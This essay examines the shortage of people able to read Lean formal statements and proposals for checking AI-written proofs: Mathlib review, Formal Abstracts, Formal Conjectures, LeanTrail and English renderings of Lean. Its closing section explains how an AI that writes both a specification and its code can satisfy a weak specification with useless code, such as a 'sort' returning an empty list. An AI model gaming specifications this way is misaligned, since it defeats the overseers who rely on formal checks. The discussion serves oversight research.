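Auditing a formal statement requires someone who can read it. Nobody has counted the people who can, and a count would have to separate three skills: writing Lean proofs, reading Lean statements, and judging whether a statement matches what specialists in its field mean.

People can have one of these skills without the others. By Rothgang's count, 28 people contributed to the Lean proof of Carleson's theorem, many of them undergraduates or mathematicians from outside analysis. They worked from a detailed written proof, so they could fill in a step without being able to tell whether a definition matched the usual one in harmonic analysis.

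An analyst could have the opposite problem, because Mathlib often uses unfamiliar names. For example, it has no separate definition of a vector space, so "V is a vector space over K" is written `Module K V`. Modules are more general, but a module over a field is a vector space. The subspace that contains only zero is written `⊥`, or "bot", because it is at the bottom when subspaces are ordered by inclusion. None of this is difficult, but a specialist has to learn it before judging a statement.

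### Contributors, reviewers and the queue

People usually cite the number of Mathlib contributors, which Rothgang put at 770 in August 2026. This count includes everyone whose code has ever entered the library. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, noticed that the total kept rising while the number of lines added each month did not. One explanation he considered was that an old contributor stopped for every new one who started. If that is still true, far fewer than 770 contributors are active.

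The growth in the total number of Mathlib contributors is hard to interpret too. Levinson (2024), in *Number of contributors to mathlib?*, found a figure of around 300, thought it looked low, and wondered whether it covered only the Lean 4 version. The total also leaves out people who can read Lean but have never submitted code to Mathlib.

It is better documented that Mathlib's 60 reviewers can read definitions. Only 28 of them, the maintainers, can accept a contribution, and *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reported the same number of maintainers 19 months earlier. The other reviewers reduce the maintainers' work by approving some contributions first, as they had for 1,659 of the 4,986 contributions in Rothgang's figures.

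Many more than 60 people can read Lean. Mathlib's reviewers also judge whether code is general, reusable and consistent with the rest of the library, but checking whether a theorem matches a paper doesn't require those skills.

Reviewers were already short of time before the large AI-written projects of 2026. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for its first year reported about 300 contributions waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. The initiative launched in September 2025 (Commelin 2026, *The Mathlib Initiative*) and aimed to answer within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. The pool of open contributions has since grown, partly because of AI coding tools, according to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. Rothgang warns that people who submit AI-written code they don't understand may mean well but risk burning out reviewers.

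The length of this queue shows how little spare capacity the reviewers have, but it does not measure how many statements need a reader, because most AI-written theorems never enter the queue. Rothgang advises new contributors to start small and work up to 100 to 200 lines at a time. At that size, the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups would take 28 to 56 contributions.

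Membership of the Lean community's Zulip chat server is an even poorer guide to how many people can read a Lean statement. Anyone can join, and Liehr and colleagues recommend joining as one of the first steps for people who don't yet know Lean.

| Figure | What it measures | Why it is not a count of readers |
|---|---|---|
| 770 contributors | Everyone who has ever added code to Mathlib | Includes people who have stopped and omits readers who never contributed |
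| 60 reviewers, including 28 maintainers | People trusted to review Mathlib code | Requires more skills than checking a statement does |
| About 300 contributions waiting | Mathlib's backlog when the roadmap was written | Omits most AI-written theorems |
| Zulip membership | Accounts on a chat server | Includes beginners and onlookers |

There is no register of research mathematicians, but if the world has 100,000, a round number chosen for illustration, Mathlib's contributors would equal less than 1% of them and its reviewers 0.06%. More people can presumably read Lean than have contributed to Mathlib, since reading is easier and universities teach courses on Lean. A few thousand readers seems a reasonable guess, which would equal a few percent of the assumed 100,000.

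### Specialists who also read Lean

A few thousand readers could be plenty if any of them could check any theorem. But a result about von Neumann algebras needs somebody who knows the field, and only a small number of people may know it well enough. Suppose that each specialist has the same independent chance of being able to read Lean. This table gives the probability that a specialty has no Lean reader at all:

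| Share of mathematicians who read Lean | Specialty of 20 people | Specialty of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 3% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | Under 0.01% |

Lean spreads through colleagues, so one specialty may have a dozen readers while a neighbouring one has none. That makes gaps more likely than the table suggests. Mathlib's reviewers are also spread unevenly. Rida, a graduate student who co-wrote *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*, has had trouble getting contributions in differential geometry accepted.

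In its full form, OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture gives infinitely many different groups with the same von Neumann algebra. Anyone who reads Lean well could confirm that the formal statement expresses this for groups satisfying the stated conditions. According to MathWorld, the result also answers a question Popa asked in 2013, whether only finitely many such groups could share an algebra, but recognizing this takes some knowledge of the field.

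Someone who reads a lot of Lean code still needs to know which parts matter. According to 梦晨, J. L. Nielsen prepared his critique of this counterexample by matching the mathematical objects to line numbers in OpenAI's 37,000-line file. He then followed the proof of one of the conjecture's two conditions through about 180 lines, although the kernel had already checked it. He could have started at the main theorem, on line 36,954, and worked back through the definitions it uses.

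A person who has all the necessary knowledge can check a Lean statement very quickly. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck asked some 60 years ago whether the same holds for group schemes, a generalization of groups used in algebraic geometry. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard an AI-written Lean file of 1,076 lines with a counterexample of order 4. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard reports that he took less than five minutes to compile the file and confirm that it stated the right claim using only Mathlib's concepts. Few people could have done it faster, since he helps maintain Mathlib and had once spent a week on the problem.

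That may be why so many people ask Buzzard. In May the Fields medallist Mike Freedman, now at the company Logical Intelligence, asked him to look at its formalization of the Erdős unit-distance counterexample, and Anthropic later consulted him about Fermat's Last Theorem. This could mean that suitable readers are scarce, or just that he is the best known.

Other specialists may rely on a Lean proof without reading its statement. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a proof by OpenAI that starts where his own paper left off. He presumes it is correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all", and plans to spend his time understanding the argument. This is the appeal to authority that Benjamin Friedman describes on Proofs and Prompts. It is reasonable to trust the kernel in this way, but the theorem is only verified if somebody has also compared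 it with the formal statement.

In 2020 a result in computer science refuted another of Connes's conjectures, posed in 1976. Operator algebraists understood the conjecture but could not readily follow the proof. Vern Paulsen of the University of Waterloo told Quanta Magazine (2020) that the field might have been closer to digesting the result if more of its members had followed the relevant work for the previous couple of years. A specialty will have the same problem with Lean if none of its members learn to read it before an important Lean proof appears, although learning to read Lean statements should take far less than two years.

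### How long it takes to learn

The best evidence on how long it takes to learn to read Lean comes from Mitchell Taylor, who attended a course that his colleague Jaume de Dios Pont taught at ETH Zürich in autumn 2025. Taylor had little programming experience, missed several lectures and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. Even so, he says that once AI could write the code, roughly ten hours of class time were enough for him to check confidently that his own papers were formalized correctly.

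His collaborator Lukas Liehr had no experience with Lean before March 2026. Taylor says Liehr became completely fluent within a few weeks and has since produced several million lines of code. More than a dozen people in their field have now verified papers in Lean. Their shared guide says that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. A reader needs to recognize variables, hypotheses and conclusions, while someone writing a proof by hand has to supply every step and know which tactics will work.

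All of this is encouraging, but it comes from people describing how they checked their own theorems with AI help. An author already knows what a theorem should state, including assumptions the paper leaves out, and so may notice at once if the formal statement omits one. But an author may also read the intended meaning into code that means something slightly different. Freer and Subramanian therefore recommend that someone other than the author read a formal statement before anyone puts effort into proving it.

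Taylor's group also had unusually good support. David Muñoz-Lahoz built a Lean library for Banach lattices, their shared subject, and taught others to use it. The dozen or so are also only the people who succeeded, and nobody reports how many colleagues tried and gave up, or how many errors the successful ones missed. Liehr produced several million lines of Lean code by directing an AI, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong definition.

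Even if Taylor's estimate is several times too low, training seems to take little time compared with auditing. Training ten specialists for ten hours each would take 100 hours, the same as five audits in Kallel and El Louadi's example, so a small field could add several readers in a month.

### Games, courses and a bootcamp

Most teaching material is about writing proofs. The Natural Number Game, which de Dios Pont's course began with, introduces Lean through interactive puzzles. It's a good way to learn the notation, but the game supplies the statements, so players don't practice deciding whether a statement is right.

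Liehr and colleagues used a game to practice spotting errors in Lean statements. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from Mathlib and the other containing a subtle error, then tried to identify the correct version and explain what was wrong with the other. They found this fun and effective. Groups that recorded their scores would also produce some of the missing data on how many errors people notice. However, errors that a model inserts on request may be easier to spot than those it makes by accident.

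University courses take much more time. Buzzard wrote the handbook for his Imperial College London course, *Formalising Mathematics*, for people with about the background of a final-year mathematics undergraduate. The Math AI Lab at the University of Washington held two 90-minute meetings a week in spring 2026 and expected at least five more hours of work from each student. The goal was a publication or a significant contribution to open-source code. The Simons Foundation's *2025 MPS Workshop on Lean* devoted a week to three courses for PhD students and postdocs, which taught undergraduate mathematics alongside Lean and aimed to bring them to "serious Lean proficiency".

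The first Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp trained people who already contributed to Mathlib. It began on 30 March 2026 in Stockholm and lasted four days. Lectures covered the tools for reviewing, how to organize the work, and how to state theorems and definitions well. Participants then reviewed real contributions in three groups, and the lecturers checked their reviews.

Hannah and Rida do not say how many people attended the first bootcamp, but most were early in their careers. Hannah had contributed to Mathlib but never reviewed anyone else's code. Rida had been reviewing for two years and still struggled to suggest more than minor style changes. Both became more confident, and Mathlib accepted some of the contributions Rida had reviewed. They and many other participants planned to keep reviewing. Two volunteers' accounts are weak evidence about the whole group, but Rida's experience suggests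 that practice alone may not make someone a good reviewer. A second bootcamp will take place near Bonn in January 2027.

Adding definitions to Mathlib can help as much as training readers, because it leaves readers with less to check. In *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future*, Riehl (2026) announced a month-long workshop in March and April 2027 at which Lean experts from different fields will write material that mathematicians need.

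Some projects try to make statements accessible to people with no training in Lean. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an experimental website, shows passages from papers beside their Lean versions and lets readers click through to the definitions. It carries a warning that people still have to verify whether the two match. A specialist might be able to do this for a short theorem with familiar notation, but would need a person or a tool to explain the code for most other theorems.

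### AI as an interpreter

A specialist and a Lean expert can check a statement together, but this takes both people's time. A language model can replace the Lean expert for almost no money and at any hour. With a good enough model, every mathematician who can describe a theorem in their own field could help check its formal statement.

Freer and Subramanian describe a tool that already does some of this. In its Socratic mode, an AI agent looks up the relevant definitions in Mathlib and asks the user questions at a suitable level. In their example, someone learning about *measurability*, a condition used throughout probability theory, describes it only for Borel sets, which require a notion of nearness between points. The agent replies that Lean's definition doesn't require one, which leads the user to the more general idea. Because the agent looks up the definitions, its explanation doesn't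 depend only on the model's training.

But the specialist now has to trust the explanation as well as the kernel and Mathlib. A model may describe what the author intended instead of what the code means. Miller's faulty definition in the Vlasov project contained the expression `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ φ`, which had once meant that φ was smooth but no longer did. A model trained on older code could easily explain it as "φ is smooth", and a specialist would have no reason to object.

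Suppose a specialist would notice 80% of errors if the model's explanations were always accurate, but its explanations hide a quarter of those errors. The specialist then notices only 60%. As with AI reviewers, the loss could be greater when the same model wrote the statement. If a thousand specialists rely on one model, they may all miss the same error, whereas people who read Lean for themselves would make different mistakes.

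The specialist can limit this risk by giving the model only the Lean code, without the paper or any comments, so that it can't repeat the author's description. The specialist can also have a second model from another company explain the same code, and look more closely wherever the two explanations disagree.

The specialist can also use the kernel to test whether a definition means what it should. For example, a specialist who doesn't read Lean could ask the model to prove that 3x + 1 satisfies the faulty definition of "all coefficients are odd", which no polynomial satisfied. The model couldn't prove this, but it could prove the opposite, and the kernel would check that proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the line about 3x + 1 means what it should, but that takes far less skill than reading the definition. The method finds only errors that affect an example the specialist thought to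 try.

AI might also reduce the workload of Mathlib's reviewers. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark built from real contributions, is meant to test whether language models can help judge which ones are ready to merge. A high score would not show that a model can explain definitions to outsiders, because the benchmark also covers Mathlib's conventions and what belongs in the library.

### Finding out whether readers are the bottleneck

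The mathematicians who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day had no trouble finding people to read its statement, but few theorems attract that much attention. OpenAI's October release is a more ordinary case. Leaving out the papers whose Lean code is for a different theorem, Buzzard's figures on Xena imply roughly 252 statements to compare with their papers:

| Time for each statement | Total | Share for each of 60 readers |
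|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, as for Buzzard's counterexample | 21 hours | 21 minutes |
| 20 hours, as in Kallel and El Louadi's example | 5,040 hours | 84 hours |

If checking a statement typically takes five minutes, Mathlib's reviewers could check a single release in an afternoon, provided they covered all the right specialties. The obstacle would then be matching statements to specialists, or a lack of interest in the results. If it typically takes 20 hours, each reviewer would need about two weeks of full-time work.

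Timing specialists as they check a random sample of these statements would show which is closer to the truth. Somebody could also post each check as a public request and record how long it took for a suitable reader to agree to do it. If most of the delay came before anyone agreed, they should ask the people who declined whether they lacked knowledge of Lean, specialist knowledge or time. There would be reason to expect much from more Lean courses only if people declined because they didn't know Lean.

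A survey could test randomly chosen mathematicians from each specialty on a short Lean statement from their own field, rather than ask them to rate their own skill. Some statements would contain planted errors, and half the mathematicians could use an AI interpreter. The survey would estimate how many specialists can read Lean unaided, how many more can do so with AI, and how often the AI misleads them.

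Taylor's ten hours should be tested in a separate trial. Mathematicians who don't know Lean could take a course of that length and then check other people's theorems alongside experienced readers. If they caught nearly as many errors, a shortage of readers would be easy to fix. If they did well only on their own papers, authors could check their own theorems, but outsiders would still need a more experienced reader to confirm those checks.

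## Proposals for making statements easier to inspect

Possible responses to a shortage of Lean readers include training more people and reducing the work each reader has to do. A formal statement can be hard to inspect because it is long, its definitions are unfamiliar, or Lean's syntax is hard to read. Readers also duplicate work when several projects define the same notion separately. Most proposals address only one or two of these problems.

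### Formal Abstracts

The most ambitious proposal, Formal Abstracts, is older than AI-written proofs. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, started the project in 2017. According to its website, a *formal abstract* expresses the main results of a paper in a formal language and omits the proofs. Despite the name, it is not a translation of the paper's own abstract.

Hales, in *Formal Abstracts*, a 2018 talk, argued that nobody could reasonably demand formal proofs of everything with the technology of the time, but that formal statements were within reach. He proposed a service that would do three things:

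1. State the main theorems of every published mathematics paper in a language that both people and machines can read.
2. Link each term in those statements to a precise definition, also readable by both.
3. Ground every statement and definition in a foundational system, such as Lean's type theory.

One theorem he suggested as an exercise was Maryna Viazovska's result that no packing of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than the E₈ packing. A reader could follow links from "packing", "density" and "E₈" to their definitions, and from those to further definitions, without reading any proofs.

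Hales wanted the service mainly for searching, machine learning and a "Google Earth for mathematics", but the design also suits someone who has to check what an AI has proved. The service omits proofs, so there is less to read. Its shared definitions would save repeated work, and its links would make unfamiliar terms easy to look up, though the reader would still have to understand them.

The Sloan Foundation (2018) gave Hales $582,852 to begin the project. Under the plan described in van Doorn's *Formal Abstracts* (2018), mathematicians would submit statements through a web page that required no training in type theory, a team in Hanoi would turn them into polished code, and editors and referees would review the results. Van Doorn also called the project "vaporware" at the time.

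The first challenge was the classification of finite simple groups, which van Doorn and three colleagues, including Hales, had stated in Lean by June 2019. They skipped the proofs by declaring an axiom from which any claim follows:

```
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P
```

Van Doorn reported that this took much less time than ordinary formalization, both because there were no proofs and because authors could use equivalent definitions interchangeably, as mathematicians do on paper. A library of proofs needs one consistent way to express, say, that a set is not empty, because later proofs depend on the choice.

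The project did not get much further. Bordg (2020), in *formal abstracts*, noted on the Lean community's chat server that it was not accepting contributions by June 2020. The following February, Huỳnh (2021), in *is formal abstracts maintained*, found that it seemed inactive. The project's website still describes a "design phase".

Missing definitions were one obstacle. When the grant was announced, Buzzard (2018) wrote in *FABSTRACTS funded* that he expected mathematicians to need a stock of familiar definitions and help with Lean's learning curve. Hales's 2018 slides suggest how large that stock would have to be. They include a poster by Kenny Lau, whose Lean statement of a special case of the local Langlands correspondence, a result in number theory, came with 3,102 lines of code.

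Lean was another obstacle. Hales (2019), in *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking*, complained that Lean was very hard to learn and that each new version broke the libraries written for the previous one. He turned to designing a restricted form of English that Lean could read. Buzzard reported in 2021 that others were meanwhile formalizing the definitions that modern theorems need, and those definitions went into Mathlib.

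### Definitions that no proof has tested

Even a finished collection of formal abstracts would have faced an objection its builders knew well, that statements are very hard to get fully right without formalizing the whole proof. Freek Wiedijk raised it in a message quoted by Solovay (2018) in *What is the current state of the research about proving FLT?*. Van Doorn made the same point about definitions in his 2018 slides and added that one definition in the Kepler project took nearly 40 revisions. He proposed to "Do Formal Abstracts anyway".

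Van Doorn's definition of the Leech lattice relies on the assertion that a suitable lattice exists, which the `omitted` axiom accepts without proof. If somebody typed 5 instead of 4 as the minimum squared length, no such lattice would exist, but the mistake could go unnoticed because nobody had to prove the assertion. If somebody left out the length condition, the assertion would be true, so even proving it would not reveal the mistake. Finding that mistake would require trying to prove that only one lattice fits the description.

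The best test of the objection so far comes from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months they wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers that this leading journal had published since 2020, and supplied no proofs. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors:

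| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption | 7 |
| The Lean statement was wrong | 11 |

So people experienced in both Lean and the mathematics had left mistakes in 22% of the statements. This supports Wiedijk and is good evidence that AI auditors catch errors that careful human reviewers miss. Most of the gaps in the published theorems were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, but the bound fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is 0.

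But nobody had to formalize the original proofs to find these errors. The AI's instructions were to try special cases of definitions and look for an easy proof or disproof. The team corrected the statements and released them on 17 August 2026. By 2 October, other people's AI systems had proved 40 of the 50, and nobody had found another misformalization.

The objection applies more strongly to a collection like Hales's planned Formal Abstracts, which would have depended on far more untested definitions. Browning and colleagues took most of their definitions from Mathlib, where existing proofs had already tested them, and 36 of the 50 statements needed no other definitions.

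However, the reason for leaving out proofs has weakened. *What is the point of computers?* (2021) estimated that formalizing every proof in the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, would take many person-decades, while formalizing only the definitions and statements would be much simpler. AI systems have since written Axiom's library, which is based on the Stacks Project. A project like Hales's could now publish statements first and let AI systems test them by trying to prove them. Google DeepMind's collection works in a similar way.

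### Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of Lean statements, mostly without proofs, like Formal Abstracts, but this collection concentrates on problems and anyone can contribute. Of its 7,559 statements, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems. Each statement has tags for its subject and status, and a comment beside the Lean code with the problem in ordinary language.

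Most of the rest exist to test the others. Contributors who introduce a definition are encouraged to prove simple facts about it, and the collection has 2,144 such tests. The earlier example of even numbers, in which `IsEven` depends on a definition called `twice`, could have had these two:

```
example : IsEven 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩

example : ¬ IsEven 3 := by
  rintro ⟨k, hk⟩
  simp only [twice] at hk
  omega
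```

If `twice` contained the mistyped `n + n + n`, neither test would compile. A reader who doesn't want to study the definition can instead read the two claims that 4 is even and 3 is not. Tests make unfamiliar definitions easier to trust, but they only cover the cases somebody thought to include.

Contributors now write most new entries with AI tools. Human reviewers must still approve each entry, and they use language models to compare the Lean version with its source. To catch misformalizations, Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove submissions, both before and after they enter the collection. Anyone can propose a correction. Browning and colleagues report 511 accepted corrections by 2 October 2026, though they count differently from the maintainers.

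Sometimes the original problem needs correcting. Erdős Problem 978 concerned whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to state this in Lean showed that it needed more hypotheses, including that k is greater than 3 and not a power of 2. The informal version now includes them.

The collection saves the most work when somebody announces a major result. People had already written and vetted Lean statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere, so formal proofs checked against those statements could confirm the claimed solutions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem also used the collection's statement, changing only details such as imports and notation. Once a statement has been read carefully, everyone who later claims a solution can use it. But readers who want to check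 the statement themselves still have to understand Lean's syntax, and most new theorems were never listed as conjectures.

### Putting the claim in its own file

For a theorem that nobody stated in advance, the author can at least make the statement easy to find. In December 2025 the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk wanted to know whether a long Lean file, which the AI prover Aristotle had spent about 30 hours writing, proved that y² + x³y + z³ + 3 is never 0 for whole numbers x, y and z (Grechuk 2025, *Understanding output of Lean web interface*). He had checked the statement and searched for `sorry`, and was dismayed to learn that this was not enough.

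Kim Morrison, who works on Lean and Mathlib, replied with a convention for publishing AI-written proofs. The claim goes in a file of its own, with no proof, no special notation, no imports except Mathlib and ideally few or no new definitions. For Grechuk's theorem, everything after the import could be:

```
def NeverZero : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z : ℤ, y^2 + x^3 * y + z^3 + 3 ≠ 0
```

The AI can put anything in the other files, as long as they end with a theorem of type `NeverZero`. Aristotle's theorem had two further hypotheses, called `CubicResidueProperty` and `Buell3Property`. Grechuk knew about them, but somebody who read only the conclusion could have missed them. Buzzard pointed out that a hypothesis with a name like that could turn out to be 2 + 2 = 5. A proof that assumes these two hypotheses without proving them would not be a proof of `NeverZero`.

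The ban on notation has a similar purpose. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file that redefines + on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The theorem looks false, but it means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. Rute also wanted someone to write the reference statement independently of the solution and test it extensively. Comparator can then match the proof to that statement.

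Morrison wanted the community to insist on this format for "big claims". It greatly reduces the amount to read, as the Carleson project's 170-line file showed, and makes it clear where to start. It doesn't make the syntax easier to read, and it can't remove definitions that the theorem needs.

The Annals project gives a rough idea of how often a file with no new definitions is possible. Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers in their period by how hard the main theorem would be to state:

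| Rating | Papers | Stated so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Mathlib has every definition needed | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 |
| 5: the definitions would be a major research project | 30 | 0 |

By this estimate, only about one paper in five could follow Morrison's format with Mathlib alone. The share depends heavily on the subject. The team stated 8 of the 13 combinatorics papers, but only 2 of 29 on partial differential equations and none of 16 on Lie groups and related topics. The sample comes from one journal and can't represent all of mathematics, but it is less selective than the examples people usually use in arguments.

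Statements about simple mathematical objects are also easier to inspect. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, describes its risk of misformalization as relatively low because the statements need little beyond integers and elementary operations. Some risk remains, since many corrections to *Formal Conjectures* concerned slips as basic as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0.

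### Reviewing a definition once for everyone

Morrison thinks authors who need new definitions should submit them to Mathlib for peer review. Once Mathlib accepts a definition, every later statement can use it without another audit, and other resources can link to it. The Lean LMFDB Bridge Project connects explanatory entries in a large database of number theory to the corresponding Mathlib definitions, so it carries out the second part of Hales's plan for that field.

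Moving material into Mathlib takes reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues finished the Carleson project in July 2025 and plan to move about 9,600 of its 35,600 lines into Mathlib. Fourteen months later, Mathlib had merged 111 contributions from the project, five more were under review, and the transfer was still going on.

Nobody knows how much remains to be done for mathematics as a whole. In *O(1000) definitions for Annals* (2026), Johan Commelin questions Buzzard's estimate that papers in the Annals need on the order of 1,000 more definitions. Commelin would have guessed at least ten times as many. Mathlib then had 124,201 definitions, so if only 1,000 were missing, it would already have been 99% complete, but his impression was that it was at most 10% complete. He acknowledges that he and Buzzard may be counting different things, because one notion in a paper can take many definitions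 in Lean.

Definitions in Mathlib also have to be useful in later proofs, not just correct. Buzzard noted in 2021 that Wikipedia lists 11 equivalent definitions of a discrete valuation ring, and somebody had to choose the one that would work best. The definition of a scheme, the basic object of modern algebraic geometry, took several years of thought and several wrong approaches. Definitions in Formal Abstracts could be written without weighing such choices, which made the project faster but left them less useful for proving things.

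Lean Pool, a newer library, avoids the queue for Mathlib's human review by using automatic checks and language models instead. It has grown to 129 projects and about 900,000 lines. People can build on its existing code rather than repeat the work, but readers can't assume that experts have approved its definitions.

Even an expert-approved definition may not be the one a particular paper uses. Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, distinguishes equivalent definitions, which are harmless, from conventions that really differ, such as those for the Fourier transform. Some authors put a factor of 2π in the exponent, which makes the transform preserve the total energy ∫|f|². Without that factor, the transform multiplies the energy by 2π. A theorem with an exact constant can therefore be true under one convention and false under the other. Browning and colleagues found that papers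 often leave such choices unstated, and had to ask some authors what they had meant.

### Matching a paper with its code

A statement file covers a paper's main theorem, but a paper may have dozens of lemmas and definitions that readers want to reuse. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, present LeanTrail, a tool that looks for the Lean counterpart of each one. It works in four steps:

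1. It extracts the definitions, lemmas and theorems from the paper, and the declarations from the Lean project.
2. For each item in the paper, it uses the wording and names to pick the 20 most promising declarations.
3. A language model decides whether any of them is equivalent to the item, partly matches it or does not match.
4. Separately, an ordinary program checks whether the proof depends on a `sorry` anywhere. The model never sees the result, so it cannot pass off an unfinished proof as complete.

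LeanTrail also searches the project's *blueprint*, a detailed plan in ordinary language, if there is one. It then puts each item in one of five categories. Two annotators who knew Lean classified 98 items from three projects as a test:

| Category | Meaning | Items in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized | Lean has an equivalent statement with a complete proof | 7 |
| Statement only | The statement is equivalent, but its proof is unfinished or its status unknown | 5 |
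| Partial | Lean or the blueprint has the same intended result with a material difference | 23 |
| Blueprint only | The plan includes the item, but Lean has no match | 13 |
| Missing | Neither has a match | 50 |

One of the partial matches is a real case of the quantifier error that Kallel and El Louadi warned about. A theorem limits the size of a set A of whole numbers up to N that contains no three evenly spaced numbers. The paper uses one constant c for all sets, but in the Lean version c can depend on A and N. A smaller c gives a weaker limit, so a proof of the Lean version can use a c so small that the limit is almost meaningless.

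LeanTrail chose the right category for 91.8% of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Those figures slightly overstate its performance, because half of the items were missing and the tool almost never confused a missing item with one that had a match. The kinds of error matter more than the overall accuracy. With Gemini, 17.9% of the items that LeanTrail reported as formalized were misclassified. With GPT-6 Sol, it never made an item look more complete than it was, but it recognized only 52.4% of the formalized items, often because it rejected matches over harmless differences such as a rounded number.

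For an audit, GPT-6 Sol's caution is safer than the opposite fault, because a false assurance may never be discovered, while a false alarm takes up some of a person's time. But the sample is small. A model that missed 12% of partial matches would still catch all 23 about 1 time in 20. Venturim and colleagues advise people to confirm every "formalized" result before relying on it.

LeanTrail mainly shortens the search for the right line of code, which is useful when a project has hundreds of declarations. It should also expose cases like the OpenAI papers whose code proves a different theorem from the one stated in the paper. But it gives the model only the statements of declarations, not their bodies. The mistyped `n + n + n` would change the meaning of a theorem without changing a word of its statement, so the error would not appear in the model's input. A person still has to find and read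 the definitions, perhaps with Lean Atlas.

### Displaying Lean as English

With all of these proposals, the reader still has to read Lean's syntax. Hales hoped to avoid this with a *controlled natural language*, a restricted form of English in which every sentence has one exact formal meaning. In Commelin (2020), *CNL and the Stack Project*, Jesse Han explains that his group's parser accepted only certain stock phrases in a certain order, so somebody would first have to rewrite ordinary mathematical prose to fit.

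*Integration of controlled natural language in formal mathematics systems* (Cerna, De Lon and colleagues, 2025) surveys later attempts. GFLean translates restricted English into Lean and handled 42 of 62 undergraduate-level statements after minor rephrasing. Verbose Lean, described in Massot's *Teaching Mathematics Using Lean and Controlled Natural Language*, lets students write proofs that look like the ones they would write on paper.

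Someone inspecting a statement written in Lean needs a translation into English. A project called Informath does this with fixed rules. Cerna and colleagues think this is easier than translating English into Lean, because a formal language has a definite set of expressions, which the rules can cover completely, and English doesn't. People can also inspect the rules once and then rely on them, which they can't do with a language model's explanation.

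Translating Lean statements into English literally, by fixed rules, could make some errors easier to spot. In the faulty version of Erdős Problem 1054, a bracket closed too late. Fixed rules might render the correct line as "the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite" and the faulty one as "the upper limit of the claim that f(n)/n is infinite". The second sounds wrong even to someone who has never seen Lean, but a language model might hide the error by translating the faulty line as the first.

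But natural English can also hide what the reader needs to know. Hales lists places where mathematicians use language loosely, such as treating a measurable function as a whole class of functions and then calling it continuous. In Lean, familiar symbols can have unusual meanings. A display that shows natural-number division as "3/2" reads well but hides the rounding that makes the answer 1. "3 divided by 2, rounded down" is clumsier but lets the reader catch the mistake. Somebody has to write such wording for each of Mathlib's conventions and update it when the library changes, and Cerna and colleagues know of no controlled language that has scaled to a library of that size.

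## Whether the same gap arises in overseeing other AI work

Miranda hopes that formal statements will help people oversee much more than mathematics. Software is the obvious next case, because programmers have proved things about programs for decades. A program's *specification* corresponds to the formal statement. It usually consists of a *precondition*, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which describes what must be true of the output. A tool called a *verifier* checks that the program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

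### How useless code can meet a specification

Suppose somebody asks an AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. This Lean code qualifies:

```
def mySort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. The kernel accepts the proof, since an empty list has no elements out of order. Adding requirements helps only if they are the right ones:

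| The result must be in order and… | A function that still passes |
|---|---|
| nothing else | Always returns the empty list |
| have the same length as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| contain the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
| contain each number as often as the input does | Only a function that really sorts |

The last specification fixes the output for every list, so no wrong answer can pass. It doesn't cover speed, so a program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order would also pass, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

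If one AI writes both a program's specification and its code, it can succeed by making the specification easier to meet. An open conjecture offers much less room for this, because whoever proves the Riemann hypothesis has to prove a statement that other people wrote first. Somebody usually has to write a new program's specification from scratch, and perhaps nobody else reads it. People also want more from a program than from the answer to a conjecture. They may need it to be fast and secure as well as correct, but think only of correctness when they specify it.

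### Bugs in verified software

Researchers found bugs in the best-known verified systems even though people wrote the specifications. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. They generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

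One of those compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation is correct. Csmith exposed six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in a front section the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could reserve 44,432 bytes of memory with an instruction that had only 16 bits for the number. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught this error, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

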